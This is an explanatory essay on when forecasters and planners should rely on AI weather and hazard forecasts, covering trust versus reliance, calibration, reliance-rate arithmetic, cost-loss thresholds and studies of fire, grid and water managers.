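# Deciding when to rely on AI forecasts under time pressure

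## What it means to rely on an AI forecast, and when reliance is warranted

An AI forecast is a prediction from a computer model trained on past records of how a situation tends to develop. Weather services and flood centres use such models daily, and some hospitals use them to spot patients who are about to get worse. To rely on a forecast is to act on it, and the person deciding often has only minutes. In a typical case, a duty forecaster at a weather service is watching a line of storms forty minutes from a town. She thinks the radar shows the storms weakening and is inclined not to issue a warning, but an AI tool puts the chance of large hail at 70%. She has about ten minutes before a warning would come too late to be much use. A false alarm may make people take the next warning less seriously, but if she holds back and the hail comes, it will catch people outdoors.

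She has to decide whether relying on the tool is warranted, meaning justified by its tested performance in that kind of situation. Neither her confidence in the tool nor the weather that follows determines whether her reliance is warranted.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Much of the vocabulary comes from research on autopilots and factory controls. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help the user reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she stands to lose something. Reliance is a behaviour. Lee and See borrow a scheme from social psychology in which beliefs feed attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust therefore doesn't always lead to reliance, which can also depend on factors such as workload or the user's confidence in her own skill.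 An operator may trust a tool and intend to use it but not have time to engage it. People can also rely on advice without trusting its source. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a bank customer who distrusts the adviser but concludes that the advice is still the best option available.

Definitions of trust vary a little. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, which is closer to an intention than an attitude, but it too reserves "reliance" for acting on the advice.

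A tool's trustworthiness is how well it does its job. Lee and See call it overtrust when a user's trust exceeds the tool's trustworthiness, and distrust when it falls short. In one of their examples of overtrust, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In an example of distrust, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

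Parasuraman and Riley (1997) named the corresponding behaviours. "Use" is an operator's choice to turn automation on or off. "Misuse" is over-reliance, or following a tool one should have doubted, and "disuse" is under-reliance, or ignoring a tool one should have followed. They trace much disuse to false alarms, which can outnumber correct ones when the event is rare. Suppose severe hail falls on 10 days in 1,000, and a detector catches 9 of the 10 but raises a false alarm on 5% of the other 990 days. About 50 of its roughly 59 alarms will be false. An operator who learns to ignore the detector is responding sensibly to experience, but will also ignore the nine correct alarms. Parasuraman and Riley blame designers who balance false alarms against misses without considering how rare the event is. Designers and managers commit "abuse", the fourth term, when they automate a task without due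 regard for the effect on the people who do the remaining work.

Because trust and reliance can come apart, asking users how much they trust a tool is a poor way to find out whether they use it well. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured reliance by what people did, and argue that trust ratings do not show whether reliance was appropriate. People can, for instance, report high trust in a system that merely agrees with them. (Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices, and seven simulated the AI, so this literature says less about professional forecasters than one would like.)

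### Two meanings of "calibrated"

A forecast is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the events occur. For example, hail falls on about 30% of the occasions when the tool gives it a 30% chance. Anyone with an archive of forecasts and outcomes can check this without consulting users. Calibrated trust is a state of the user in which her trust rises and falls with the tool's actual reliability across situations.

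Forecasts and a person's trust in them can each be well calibrated without the other. If hail follows only 40% of a tool's 70% forecasts, the forecasts are badly calibrated, but a forecaster who knows this and lowers the figure to match has well-calibrated trust. Another forecaster might have a perfectly calibrated tool, treat a 70% forecast as certain, and lose trust in the tool because no hail falls three times in ten. Calibration alone also doesn't make a forecast useful. Where hail falls on one summer day in ten, a tool that forecast a 10% chance every day would be perfectly calibrated but no help on a particular evening.

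Lee and See add two further properties of appropriate trust, resolution and specificity. Resolution means that large differences in a tool's capability should produce large differences in trust. Specificity means that trust should attach to a particular function of the tool at a particular moment, not to the system as a whole. A forecaster may trust the hail tool the right amount on average and still go wrong, because she trusts it equally for an isolated afternoon storm and a line of storms at night.

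Lee and See list three bases for such trust: performance (what the tool has done), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). They report that trust with only one of these bases tends to be fragile. A forecaster judges performance mostly by verification, which means comparing past forecasts with what happened.

### How the main tools work

Forecasters use the word "guidance" for any model output or other tool they consult before issuing a forecast. *Exploring NWS Forecasters' Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness* (Cains, Wirz and colleagues, 2024), a study of the US National Weather Service (NWS), uses the word the same way. For decades, most guidance has come from physics-based models, which start from an analysis, a best estimate of the atmosphere's present state. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produces its analysis through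 data assimilation, which combines satellite, station and aircraft observations with a recent short-range forecast (*From observations to forecasts*, ECMWF, 2026). The model then solves equations of motion, heat and moisture to calculate how that state will change.

*AI for Seamless Numerical Weather-Climate Prediction*, from the UN's World Meteorological Organization (WMO), outlines how learned weather models replace physical equations with patterns from historical data. They usually learn from a reanalysis, a reconstruction of several decades of weather that a single, stable system makes from old observations. In training, the model predicts the atmosphere some hours ahead from its state at one moment, and is adjusted until its predictions come close. Feeding each prediction back in as the next starting point extends the forecast to days.

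AI weather models are fast and inexpensive to run. Digital Watch's *World Meteorological Organization*, a profile on a digital-policy site, cites ECMWF figures of up to 20% better accuracy on some measures and a roughly thousandfold saving in energy per forecast. But *Machine learning is revolutionizing weather forecasting* (Dueben, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) notes that current systems produce fewer variables at coarser steps in space and time, and still largely depend on traditional physics-based models for their training data and starting conditions. A bad analysis, meaning a poor estimate of the atmosphere's current state, can therefore spoil both AI and traditional forecasts at once. ECMWF is also bringing into real-time use a newer system that predicts directly from observations and needs no analysis.

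Other tools keep the physics-based model and correct or interpret its output. Cains and colleagues showed forecasters two such prototypes. One uses a random forest, which combines the answers of many simple decision trees, to estimate the probability of hail at least 2.54 cm across. The other uses a convolutional neural network, a method suited to spatial patterns, to estimate the probabilities that a storm is a supercell (a storm with a rotating updraught), part of an organised line, or disorganised. Both forecast up to 36 hours ahead. Tools like these can correct recurring errors in the underlying model, but they can do little if that model fails to produce the storm.

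Learned river-flow models take in rainfall, temperature and features of the catchment such as its area, slope and soil. They are trained on gauge records to predict how much water will reach a given point, and when. A model trained on many rivers can make predictions for one with few measurements, but the local forecaster then also has little data to check them against. If the rain has not yet fallen, the model needs a rainfall forecast, and any errors in that forecast carry over into its predictions.

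In late 2026, AI tools are part of routine work at the large forecasting centres. WMO's overview page, *Artificial intelligence*, lists operational systems at ECMWF and in Germany, Canada and the United States. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that hurricane forecasters are increasingly using AI. Many applications for the next few hours, or for weeks and seasons ahead, are still in testing or pilot projects. WMO also cautions that AI models may do less well where observations are sparse, in conditions unlike their training data, and in rare events. The last of these is a problem for warning desks, which deal with rare events.

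### Right and wrong over a hundred cases

To judge whether someone relied well on a tool, one has to know what she would have done without it. Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask people for a first decision, show them the AI's advice, and then ask for a final decision. If the choice is a plain yes or no, such as whether to warn, the person's first answer and the AI's advice can each be right or wrong, which makes four combinations. (A probability has to become a yes or no first, for instance by treating anything above 50% as advice to warn.)

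When person and AI agree, nobody can see which of them the final decision rested on, so Schemmer and colleagues set those cases aside. From the disagreements they compute two rates:

- The appropriate AI-reliance rate: of the cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right, the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
- The appropriate self-reliance rate: of the cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong, the share in which the person kept her own answer.

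(Their own names for these are relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance.) An invented set of 100 warning decisions shows how the rates behave.

| Person's first answer | AI's advice | Cases | What the person does | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50 | Keeps the answer | 50 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | Switches in 18 | 18 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | Holds firm in 7 | 7 |
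| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Keeps the answer | 0 |
| | | 100 | | 75 |

The appropriate AI-reliance rate is 18/30, or 0.6, and the appropriate self-reliance rate is 7/10, or 0.7. The person alone would have got 60 right, and the AI alone 80. Perfect reliance would have given 90, with the person switching in all 30 cases where only the AI was right and in none of the 10 where only the person was right. Both were wrong in the remaining 10 cases, so choosing between their answers could not have got those right.

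The tool raised her score from 60 to 75, but she would have done better by always following it. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the person and AI together outperform both the person alone and the AI alone, and this pair falls short of that standard by more than five cases.

She can tell good advice from bad to some extent, since she switched in 60% of the cases where the AI was right and only 30% of those where it was wrong. But she switched too rarely. The AI was right in 30 of their 40 disagreements, and she sided with it in only 21. As long as she leaves the agreed cases alone, the pair's score is 50 + 30*a* + 10*s*, where *a* is the AI-reliance rate and *s* the self-reliance rate. With *s* at 0.7, she would have to switch in at least 24 of the 30 cases where the AI was right for the pair to beat the AI alone.

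*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates the two faults. It defines a person's reliance level as the probability that she follows the AI when the two disagree, here 21/40, or about 0.53. If an ideal judge chose where to make the same number of switches, all 21 would fall among the 30 cases where the AI was right, and the total would be 81. So of the 15 cases between 75 and 90, nine come from following the AI too seldom and six from following it in the wrong places. (The ceiling here is 90. The paper's ceiling is what a perfectly rational person could achieve with the information available, which will usually be lower.) The two faults have different remedies. Someone who follows too seldom may just need to know how accurate the tool is, while someone who picks the wrong cases may need a better display or more reason to study it.

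Measured rates can be much lower than 0.6. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, about 200 online participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a text classifier. Without explanations, they switched to correct advice in about 30% of the relevant cases and kept their answer despite wrong advice in about 72%. When the display highlighted the words behind the advice, the rates were 39% and 69%, but only the increase was statistically significant. At the rates without explanations, the pair in the 100-case example would score about 66.

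The participants had some excuse for what looks like stubbornness. The researchers did not tell them how accurate the classifier was, and chose the reviews so that half of its advice was wrong, although it had scored 86% in testing. A forecaster who can see an AI's verified record does not have that excuse. Other experiments have since used the same pair of rates, including one with a 30-second limit in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024).

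The rates also leave out the ten cases in which the AI confirmed the person's mistake. These may be the most dangerous cases because, as *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* notes, agreeing with an AI's conclusion can reduce scrutiny of its reasoning. Researchers also don't agree on how to measure reliance. Raees and Papangelis found that ten of their 22 studies used the two rates, while another ten used a simpler approach that looks only at whether people end up following correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. That approach counts people as over-relying even if they were wrong from the start and the AI merely confirmed their mistake.

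### Judging the decision before the outcome is known

Both rates can be calculated only in hindsight, because the forecaster cannot know which row of the table she is in when she makes the decision. This is the main objection Fok and Weld (2023) raise in *In Search of Verifiability* to what they call outcome-graded reliance, the common practice of calling reliance appropriate whenever the advice turns out correct. By that standard, seeing the best doctor in the world was a mistake if the treatment happened to fail. They also imagine two identical loan applications for which an AI gives identical advice. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so following the advice counts as appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, though nobody could have told the two cases apart.

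Their alternative is strategy-graded reliance, which means following the AI when one can expect it to outperform one's own judgement, and not otherwise. This fits the definition of warranted reliance given at the outset. If the hail tool has a good tested record on storms like tonight's, the forecaster is justified in following it even if no hail falls. A correct forecast would not justify following a tool with a poor record. The two rates are still useful for summarizing many past decisions, but they are a bad way to grade a single evening's decision.

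This rule depends on what a person expects, and Fok and Weld accept that someone who misjudges her own accuracy relative to the AI's can follow it and still do worse. They set out several kinds of information she might base her expectation on. The crudest is the overall record. In the 100-case example, when the two disagree, the AI is right three times as often as she is, so if she knew nothing else she should follow it every time and score 80. To beat the AI, though, she needs to recognise the kind of case in which it tends to fail, much as an experienced photographer overrides the automatic exposure on snow.

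Suppose that 8 of the 40 disagreements concern storms at night, and that the forecaster was right in 6 of these and the AI in 2. In the other 32, the AI was right 28 times and the forecaster 4 times. If she keeps her own view at night and follows the AI otherwise, she gets 34 of the 40 disagreements right and 84 of the 100 cases overall, more than either of them alone. This gain from specificity of trust depends on the AI's errors having a pattern. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which people may learn to recognise, from random ones, which they cannot. If all the errors were random, the best policy would be to follow whichever party is better on average and stop deliberating. Eight night-time cases would also be weak evidence of a pattern, and so a weak basis for a standing exception.

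Counting errors this way treats every error as equally serious. Guo and colleagues instead score decisions by their payoff, which is closer to how forecasters have to think when deciding whether to issue a warning. If missing a hailstorm does far more harm than a needless warning, a forecaster may be right to warn even when she still believes hail is unlikely.

### What a short clock takes away

With an hour to spare, the forecaster could investigate the disagreement. The survey that Cains and colleagues gave to NWS forecasters lists 20 things a person might want from guidance, and several can serve as checks on a current forecast: seeing the inputs behind an output, comparing it with observations or with similar guidance for the same time, and watching how it has changed from one run to the next. Any of these might reveal that the 70% is based on an outdated radar scan, or that another model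 shows the same storms dying out. But each check takes time to carry out, and some results take additional time to interpret.

Waiting for the next model run is the slowest check. The Rapid Refresh Forecast System, a physics-based model that the NWS introduced in late 2026, updates every hour, according to *NOAA weather forecasting hits key milestone with Rapid Refresh Forecast System debut* (2026), an article from CIRES, a Colorado research institute whose scientists helped build the model. That is fast for such a detailed model, but if a forecaster has ten minutes left to decide and storms are forty minutes away, the next run could easily arrive after the hail. She may have time for one more look at the radar. Beyond that, she has to decide whether to follow or overrule the tool based on what she already knows about its record, and her own, on similar evenings.

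## Defining the decision: what operational users and long-term planners need from a forecast

Even if the forecaster fully trusts the hail tool's 70% forecast tonight, whether she should issue a warning also depends on how much disruption a false alarm would cause and how much harm a warning would prevent. A car owner who can park under cover in two minutes and an organiser who would have to cancel a concert can both believe the same forecast and rightly do different things.

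### How likely is likely enough

Forecast researchers usually handle this problem with the cost-loss model, which *GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI weather model, traces back to work from 1952. A user can protect herself at a cost *C*. If she does not, and the event happens, she suffers a loss *L*. Jewson, Scher and Messori (2020), in *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast*, work through the case of an organiser who may have to cancel an outdoor event. Cancelling costs *C* whatever the weather does. Going ahead costs nothing in good weather and *L* in bad weather, so if the probability of bad weather is *p*, the expected cost (the average over many such occasions) is *p* × *L*. Cancelling is the cheaper choice when *pL* is greater than *C*, or

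*p* > *C*/*L*.

If protection costs 20 and prevents a loss of 100, the user should act whenever the probability of that loss is above 0.2. If protection costs more than the loss it would prevent, it is never worth buying.

Under this rule, the hail forecaster doesn't need to accept the tool's 70% to issue a warning. Suppose a warning would do 20 units of harm, counting the disruption and some loss of credibility, and would prevent 100 units if the hail came. She should then warn whenever the chance of hail is above 20%. If hail has followed only 35% of such forecasts on evenings like this one, she should still warn. Arguing about whether the true figure is 70% or 50% would waste her ten minutes, because she should warn in either case.

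But she does need to know which side of the threshold the probability is on. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) uses the phrase "at face value" for comparing a forecast probability directly with one's threshold, without checking how reliable such forecasts have been. Suppose a tool gives a 30% chance in situations where the event has followed only 10% of the time. A user who over-relies on the tool by taking this at face value acts and pays 20, when doing nothing would have cost her 10 on average. Now suppose the 30% is correct, but the user remembers some false alarms, discounts the figure to 10% and does nothing. This under-reliance gives her an expected cost of 30, when acting would have cost 20. Either mistake costs her an extra 10 on average.

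The two mistakes usually waste different amounts. A wrong choice wastes the gap between *pL* and *C*, where *p* is the true probability. Needless protection can waste at most 20, if the event was impossible, while failing to protect can waste as much as 80, if the event was certain. So for a user with a low threshold, ignoring a good tool is potentially much worse than following a bad one, and for a user with a threshold above one half, the reverse is true. Errors that leave the forecast on the same side of the threshold waste nothing. A tool that gives 90% when the true chance is 40% is badly calibrated, but this user will still make the right decision. If it gives 22% when the true chance is 18%, she will make the wrong decision but waste only 2.

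Protection seldom prevents the whole loss, so *L* should be the part of the loss that acting would save. *A Weather Foundation Model for the Power Grid* (2025) applies the rule to crews who clear ice from power lines. Sending a crew costs $50,000 and the avoidable loss is $400,000, so the crew should set out when the probability of icing exceeds 12.5%. The paper adds a time limit. If a crew needs three hours to reach the line, it has to leave at least three hours before the ice does its damage. A later trip isn't justified, however likely the icing is.

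Putting numbers on *C* and *L* is the hard part in practice. Raeth and Ludwig (2025), in *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, looked for weather decisions whose costs had been written down explicitly and found none. They suggest that real figures may be commercially or politically sensitive. A warning desk also has to choose one threshold for thousands of people whose costs differ. The US National Academies caution, too, that psychological factors can lead people to decisions quite unlike those that "rational" models suggest. Still, even a rough ratio may be enough to show that a 50% threshold is too high.

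### The same forecast can help one user and not another

*GenCast* and several later papers use relative economic value to compare what a forecast is worth to users with different thresholds. The measure is calculated from three average expenses: what the user pays if she follows the forecast, what she would pay if she knew only how often the event occurs, and what she would pay with a perfect forecast. If the user with *C* = 20 and *L* = 100 knows only that an event happens one day in ten, her best policy is never to protect, which costs her an average of 10 a day. With a perfect forecast, she would protect only on the days the event occurs and pay an average of 2. If she follows the real forecast and pays an average of 6, she makes half of the possible saving, so the forecast's value to her is 50%. If the value is zero or less, she would do at least as well by ignoring the forecast.

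*Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) reports this measure for two kinds of AI forecast of unusually high or low values, such as very warm or cold days. A deterministic forecast gives a single predicted value, so every user gets the same yes or no, however cautious they need to be. An ensemble is a set of slightly different forecasts, and the share of them that predict the event gives its probability. One day ahead, the deterministic forecast had value only to users with a cost-loss ratio between about 0.06 and 0.56, while the ensemble had value between 0.01 and 0.89. An organiser whose cancellation fee is 70% of the potential loss would therefore benefit only from the ensemble.

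Forecasts lose value as lead times grow and events become rarer. In *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026), forecasts from every model tested were worth less at longer lead times. For rain and wind, among other variables, the models also did poorly for users with a cost-loss ratio below 0.01, who would want to protect themselves against even a 1% chance. *Beyond Mean Solar Wind Conditions* (2026) covers forecasts of the magnetic disturbances that solar activity causes near the poles. Its basic model's forecasts were worth less, and could help a narrower range of users, as the disturbances became more extreme.

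Overall accuracy may not be enough to determine which of two forecasting tools a given user should prefer. Raeth and Ludwig compared an AI ensemble, ArchesWeatherGen, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, using forecasts for Europe in 2021. They simulated users who protect crops from frost, protect people from heat, or promise wind power to the grid. The two ensembles' temperature forecasts for 15 days ahead scored similarly on a standard measure of accuracy. Yet using the AI ensemble instead of ECMWF's reduced simulated costs by up to 15% for hardy crops, which only severe cold kills, and raised them by up to 11% for frost-sensitive crops.

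Their explanation is that a user needs good probabilities mainly around the values where her decision changes. A grower whose plants die at −4 °C doesn't care whether the model is well calibrated at 10 °C. In the wind-power task, where the best amount to promise depends on the whole range of possible wind speeds, the two models differed little. The percentages are best cases, based on one year of data and invented costs. Raeth and Ludwig also scored each model against a different reconstruction of the actual weather, which could account for some of the gap. Even so, the frost result is a good reason for users to test a tool at their own threshold before choosing it.

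### Acting now or waiting for the next run

So far the user has had two options, but she can often wait for another forecast. Jewson and colleagues extend the cost-loss model to include this. Suppose that the chance of the event now stands at 30%, and that experience suggests the next run will either raise it to 60% (with probability 0.4) or lower it to 10% (with probability 0.6). The two average out at 30%, as they should if the forecasts are calibrated. Acting now costs 20. If the user waits, she will protect herself after a 60% forecast and take her chances after a 10% one. In general, the expected cost of waiting is

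*p*′*C*₁ + (1 − *p*′)*p̂L*,

where *p*′ is the probability that the next forecast will be high enough to act on, *C*₁ is what protection will cost by then, and *p̂* is the chance that the event happens anyway after a forecast that was too low to act on. If protection will still cost 20, waiting costs 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 100 = 14, so she should wait. As the event gets closer, protection tends to become more expensive or less effective, and the answer changes.

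| Protection by the time of the next run | Expected cost of waiting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|
| Still costs 20 and works fully | 14 | Wait |
| Costs 30 and works fully | 18 | Wait |
| Costs 40 and works fully | 22 | Act now |
| Costs 20 but prevents only half the loss | 26 | Act now |
| No longer possible | 30 | Act now |

*Time-Critical Reasoning* (2013) offers a way to separate what the user loses by waiting from what she gains. Its "expected cost of delayed action" is the value of the best action now minus the value of the best action later, with the probabilities held fixed. In the fourth row, a user who waited and learned nothing new would still face a 30% chance. Protection would now cost her 20 plus half of the expected loss of 30, or 35, so she would do better to go unprotected and accept the expected loss of 30. The delay has cost her 10. The new forecast recovers 4 of that,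 leaving her 6 worse off than if she had acted at once. The hail forecaster, with storms forty minutes away and an hourly model, is probably in the bottom row.

The value of waiting for a new run depends on how much the forecast is likely to change. If it would only move from 30% to 28% or 32%, the user would make the same decision either way, and waiting gains nothing. Jewson and colleagues show that when forecasts are well calibrated and their errors follow a normal distribution, the variance of the change from one run to the next equals the drop in the variance of the error. For example, if a temperature forecast has a typical error of 3 °C two days ahead and 2 °C one day ahead, the typical change between them should be √(9 − 4), or about 2.2 °C. If a tool's forecasts regularly jump by more than this, the new runs are overshooting, and users should discount part of each jump.

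Messori, Jewson and Scher (2021), in *Decide now or wait for the next forecast*, tested the method on real temperature forecasts and report that it led to better decisions than three simpler rules in most settings. In the longer paper, they add that the best of the simple rules beat it in some. The method needs an estimate of how far the next forecast might move, which an ordinary forecast leaves out. Jewson and colleagues suggest that forecast centres could calculate this routinely. Without it, a duty forecaster has to rely on her memory of how the tool usually behaves from run to run.

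### Small errors over fifty years

The same model covers decisions that last for decades. Jewson and colleagues give the example of a local government deciding whether to build a coastal flood defence meant to last until 2100. If it builds now, later projections of sea-level rise may show that the defence is too low. If it waits for better projections, the coast goes unprotected in the meantime, and the next set may be fifteen years away.

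Small, persistent errors matter much more to planners than to operational users. If the chance of a flood is *q* in any one year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one flood in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Over 50 years, that comes to about 40% if the annual chance is 1%, and about 64% if it is 2%. An emergency manager who acts only when the chance of flooding reaches 20% would treat a 1% and a 2% chance of flooding tonight the same way. But suppose a planner is considering a defence that costs half as much as the damage from a flood. Leaving aside repeat floods and the changing value of money, the planner should build it if the 50-year chance is 64% but not if it is 40%, so an error of one percentage point in the annual figure reverses the decision.

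Such an error is also very hard to detect from past events. If the true annual chance is 1%, there is a 61% probability that 50 years of records contain no flood of that size. If it is 2%, the probability is still 36%, so a record without such a flood is consistent with either figure. The operational user can detect errors more easily, at least for common events, because a tool that issues a forecast every day soon builds up a record she can check.

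The table compares what operational users and long-term planners need. It combines findings from separate studies, most of which looked at only one kind of user. Some entries follow from the arithmetic above rather than from a survey.

| | Operational user | Planning user |
|---|---|---|
| Timeliness | Output has to arrive while protection still works | A delay of weeks seldom matters |
| Run-to-run consistency | Must know how far the next run may move, to decide whether to wait | Must know how far the next set of projections may move, to decide how much margin to build in |
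| Timing error | An hour's error can make a forecast of the right event useless | The exact date hardly matters; frequency and severity do |
| Long-run bias | Matters near the threshold, and recent forecasts can reveal it | Compounds over the life of the project, and records may be too short to reveal it |
| Conditions outside the training data | An extreme event tonight | A climate that no observer has yet recorded |
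| Documentation | Known weaknesses, in a form that can be read in a minute | Data, assumptions and uncertainties, in enough detail for others to check |
| Reversibility | Can often update or cancel within hours | Can change course only at great expense, if at all |
| Accountability | Must explain one decision, soon after the event | Must justify the method to regulators and the public, perhaps decades later |

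The rows in the table affect one another. A forecaster who can cancel a warning in an hour can more easily tolerate a tool with thin documentation. A council can sometimes make a planning decision more reversible, for instance by building a sea wall that its successors can raise, though Jewson and colleagues expect that to cost more.

### Fire managers, who do both jobs

Wildfire agencies are useful for comparing these needs because the same people plan for the season and then fight the fires. *How Information Source and User Attributes Affect Use of Fire Management Information* (Frisvold, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of managers in the US Southwest in late 2021. Of 477 eligible people, 206 responded, and the main analysis covers the 175 who also gave personal details. Each manager reported which of 33 information sources they used before the fire season, when they mostly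 plan and hire, and which they used during it, when they mostly decide how to suppress fires.

Managers changed their habits modestly once the season began. The probability of using a given fire-specific source rose by about 11 percentage points, and that of using a fire decision-support tool by almost 10. The probability of using products about El Niño, which help with the seasonal outlook, fell by 4 points, and that of using drought products by about 2. Even during the season, a manager had only about a 40% chance of using any particular decision-support tool, and general weather websites were more popular. Frisvold and colleagues note that decision-support tools can take more training and more time to enter data. In their model, a manager who runs out of time decides without consulting anything further.

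The survey compares the same people in both roles, which makes it unusually direct evidence. Adding the managers' age, education, experience and type of job to the analysis raised the share of correct predictions about who used which source only from 64.3% to 64.9%. Most of the predictive power came from the season, the kind of source, the agency and the number of decisions a manager handled. But the survey measured only whether people used a source, not whether they trusted it or used it well. Planning a few months ahead is also very different from designing something to last 50 years.

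Fire managers also use planning tools for operational work. Toman, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Fire modeling and social science analysis*, interviewed 27 US fire managers and technical specialists in 2017 and found that they used models for operational decisions the designers had not intended them for. *Wildfire decision support tools* (Rapp, 2020), which draws on the same interviews, reports that tools meant to inform broad strategy also served for tactical planning and communication within the team, though they did not dictate decisions. Managers described using the models to picture how a fire might develop, to find out what lay in its path, and as a "gut check" on their own expectations.

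Interviewees told Toman and colleagues that output from the main federal decision-support system tended to arrive too late in the early stages of a fire, so crews fell back on pocket guides and preset thresholds. The system also depended on vegetation maps that local staff might update only every few years. An out-of-date map matters less to someone planning for a whole region than to someone choosing where to put a crew this afternoon. Some specialists doubted that 10 or 30 years of weather data could support estimates of events far rarer than anything in the record, a concern more typical of planners.

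Toman and colleagues also ran a choice experiment with 182 federal fire management officers, 27% of those contacted. The officers read about a fire and chose between direct attack, at the fire's edge, and indirect attack, from containment lines farther back. The researchers then varied the weather forecast and the time of year to see what would make officers switch tactics. For those who started with a direct attack, the rain forecast had the most influence, at about 31% of the total weight. For those who started with an indirect attack, the time of year had the most, at about 37%, followed by wind and rain at about 19% each. Yet the officers had less confidence in rain and wind forecasts than in humidity forecasts. Improving rain forecasts might therefore change more decisions than improving humidity forecasts by the same amount, because humidity had little influence on either group. The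 choices were hypothetical, and the officers faced no real fire or deadline.

The Risk Management Assistance dashboard, a more recent tool, is a planning product that people also use during emergencies. A machine-learning model produces the dashboard's map of likely control locations from the places where crews contained past fires. *The Diffusion of Risk Management Assistance for Wildland Fire Management* (Beeton, Aldworth and colleagues, 2025) is based on 94 usable survey responses about the 2021 fire season and interviews with 14 people who had worked on two fires in 2022. Most survey respondents found the tools accurate, easy to interpret and relevant. They used the maps during live fires to choose containment lines, to judge the risks to crews, and to explain to the public why they were not attacking a fire directly. Some said they looked for new tools because recent fires had been so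 unlike earlier ones.

But the maps assumed fixed fire conditions and did not change with the weather, so a map could still mark an area as too difficult to work in after conditions had eased enough for crews to go in. Respondents asked for maps that used current and forecast weather. Some also wanted better information on long-term risk, such as whether putting out a fire now would mean fighting it again in the same place for the next 20 years. The dashboard therefore fell somewhat short for both operational use and long-term planning. One team member remarked that people under stress default to what, or whom, they already know, which suggests that managers need to learn a tool before the fire season starts. Beeton and colleagues do not claim that their respondents represent all fire managers, and they could not calculate a response rate because nobody knows how many people used the dashboard.

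### Grid operators and grid planners

Space weather affects both operational users and long-term planners in the electricity industry. When a solar storm disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, it can drive currents through long power lines and damage transformers. The US Space Weather Advisory Group's *Results of the First National Survey of User Needs for Space Weather* (2024) draws on focus groups held in 2023 across six sectors. The electricity sector had 125 participants, divided into one group for grid operators and one for system planners and equipment experts. The other five sectors had between 9 and 30 participants each.

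The operators wanted alerts quickly. One said that instruments on the grid had picked up a strong current 90 minutes before the official alert arrived. But they did not take every kind of action on an alert alone. When forecasters warned of a severe storm in May 2024, operators began to prepare as early as six hours ahead, for instance by limiting maintenance and arranging extra generation. For more drastic steps, such as switching lines out of service, they generally waited until instruments on their own equipment showed a problem. This is roughly what the cost-loss rule implies, since precautions that cost little are worth taking on an uncertain forecast, while expensive ones require a higher probability, which a direct measurement can supply.

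The planners' chief concern was whether their models were right. Federal rules require them to test the grid against a once-in-100-years storm, which has the same 1% chance each year as the flood in the earlier example, and to correct any weakness that could bring the system down. They check a model by comparing the currents it predicts with currents measured on the grid, which requires readings of the magnetic field nearby. One participant, whose network covers several states in the Midwest and central plains, said that the closest federal observatories were in Boulder, Colorado, and Sitka, Alaska. Operators also wanted more local measurements, but they wanted them to see what was happening in real time.

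Satellite operators need both short-term and long-term forecasts. The survey's group of 16 people concerned with space traffic broadly agreed that they needed forecasts of the upper atmosphere three days ahead to avoid collisions, and up to seven days ahead for manoeuvres and tracking. To plan how they build and launch satellites, they needed predictions of solar activity five years ahead. They also asked for a statement of uncertainty with every forecast so they could judge its reliability themselves.

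Of the studies here, this study comes closest to comparing operational users with long-term planners, but its evidence has limits. The electricity groups met at an industry workshop on magnetic storms, so they probably attracted people who already took the subject seriously. The Space Weather Advisory Group does not report separate numbers for operators and planners. It also asked people what they wanted, which may not be what would improve their decisions.

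### Water managers and climate scientists

Evidence on water managers and seasonal forecasts is thinner and second-hand. Summarising earlier research, Beeton and colleagues report that managers in both the water and fire sectors saw using new predictive information as riskier than keeping to their existing practices, because they might lose the support of the public or their own leaders. They also note that many users still consider forecasts inaccurate even though accuracy has improved. If so, a water manager may leave a good seasonal forecast unused for reasons that have little to do with its quality. If water runs short, a manager who released it early because of a new model has to defend the model as well as the decision, while one who followed the usual procedure can point to that procedure. In the cost-loss model, this raises the cost of acting for the manager, though not necessarily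 for the people who depend on the reservoir.

Climate scientists have their own reasons to be cautious about AI. Many planning decisions depend on physics-based climate models, which are slow and require a lot of computing power, so researchers have trained machine-learning emulators to reproduce or extend the models' output with much less computation. *How Can Machine Learning Emulators Best Support Climate Science* (Schmidt, Benson and colleagues, 2026) argues that climate scientists often don't use these emulators at all. Its example is ACE2, a prominent emulator. Of the 60 papers that had cited the original ACE2 publication by mid-June 2026, only two had used the emulator in a concrete practical application.

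That count is a rough indicator, since papers often cite a method without using it and ACE2 was still quite new. The rest of the case relies on the informed opinion of researchers who work between the two fields, not on a survey. They describe the emulators' output as already strong and think the main problems are poorly understood assumptions and uncertainties, documentation that doesn't suit applied researchers, and benchmarks that rank emulators without showing whether any of them is adequate for a particular job. Scientists may also prefer a familiar model to a new one because they already know its faults. Planners have some reason to share that preference, because they can allow for a bias in a design only if they know about it.

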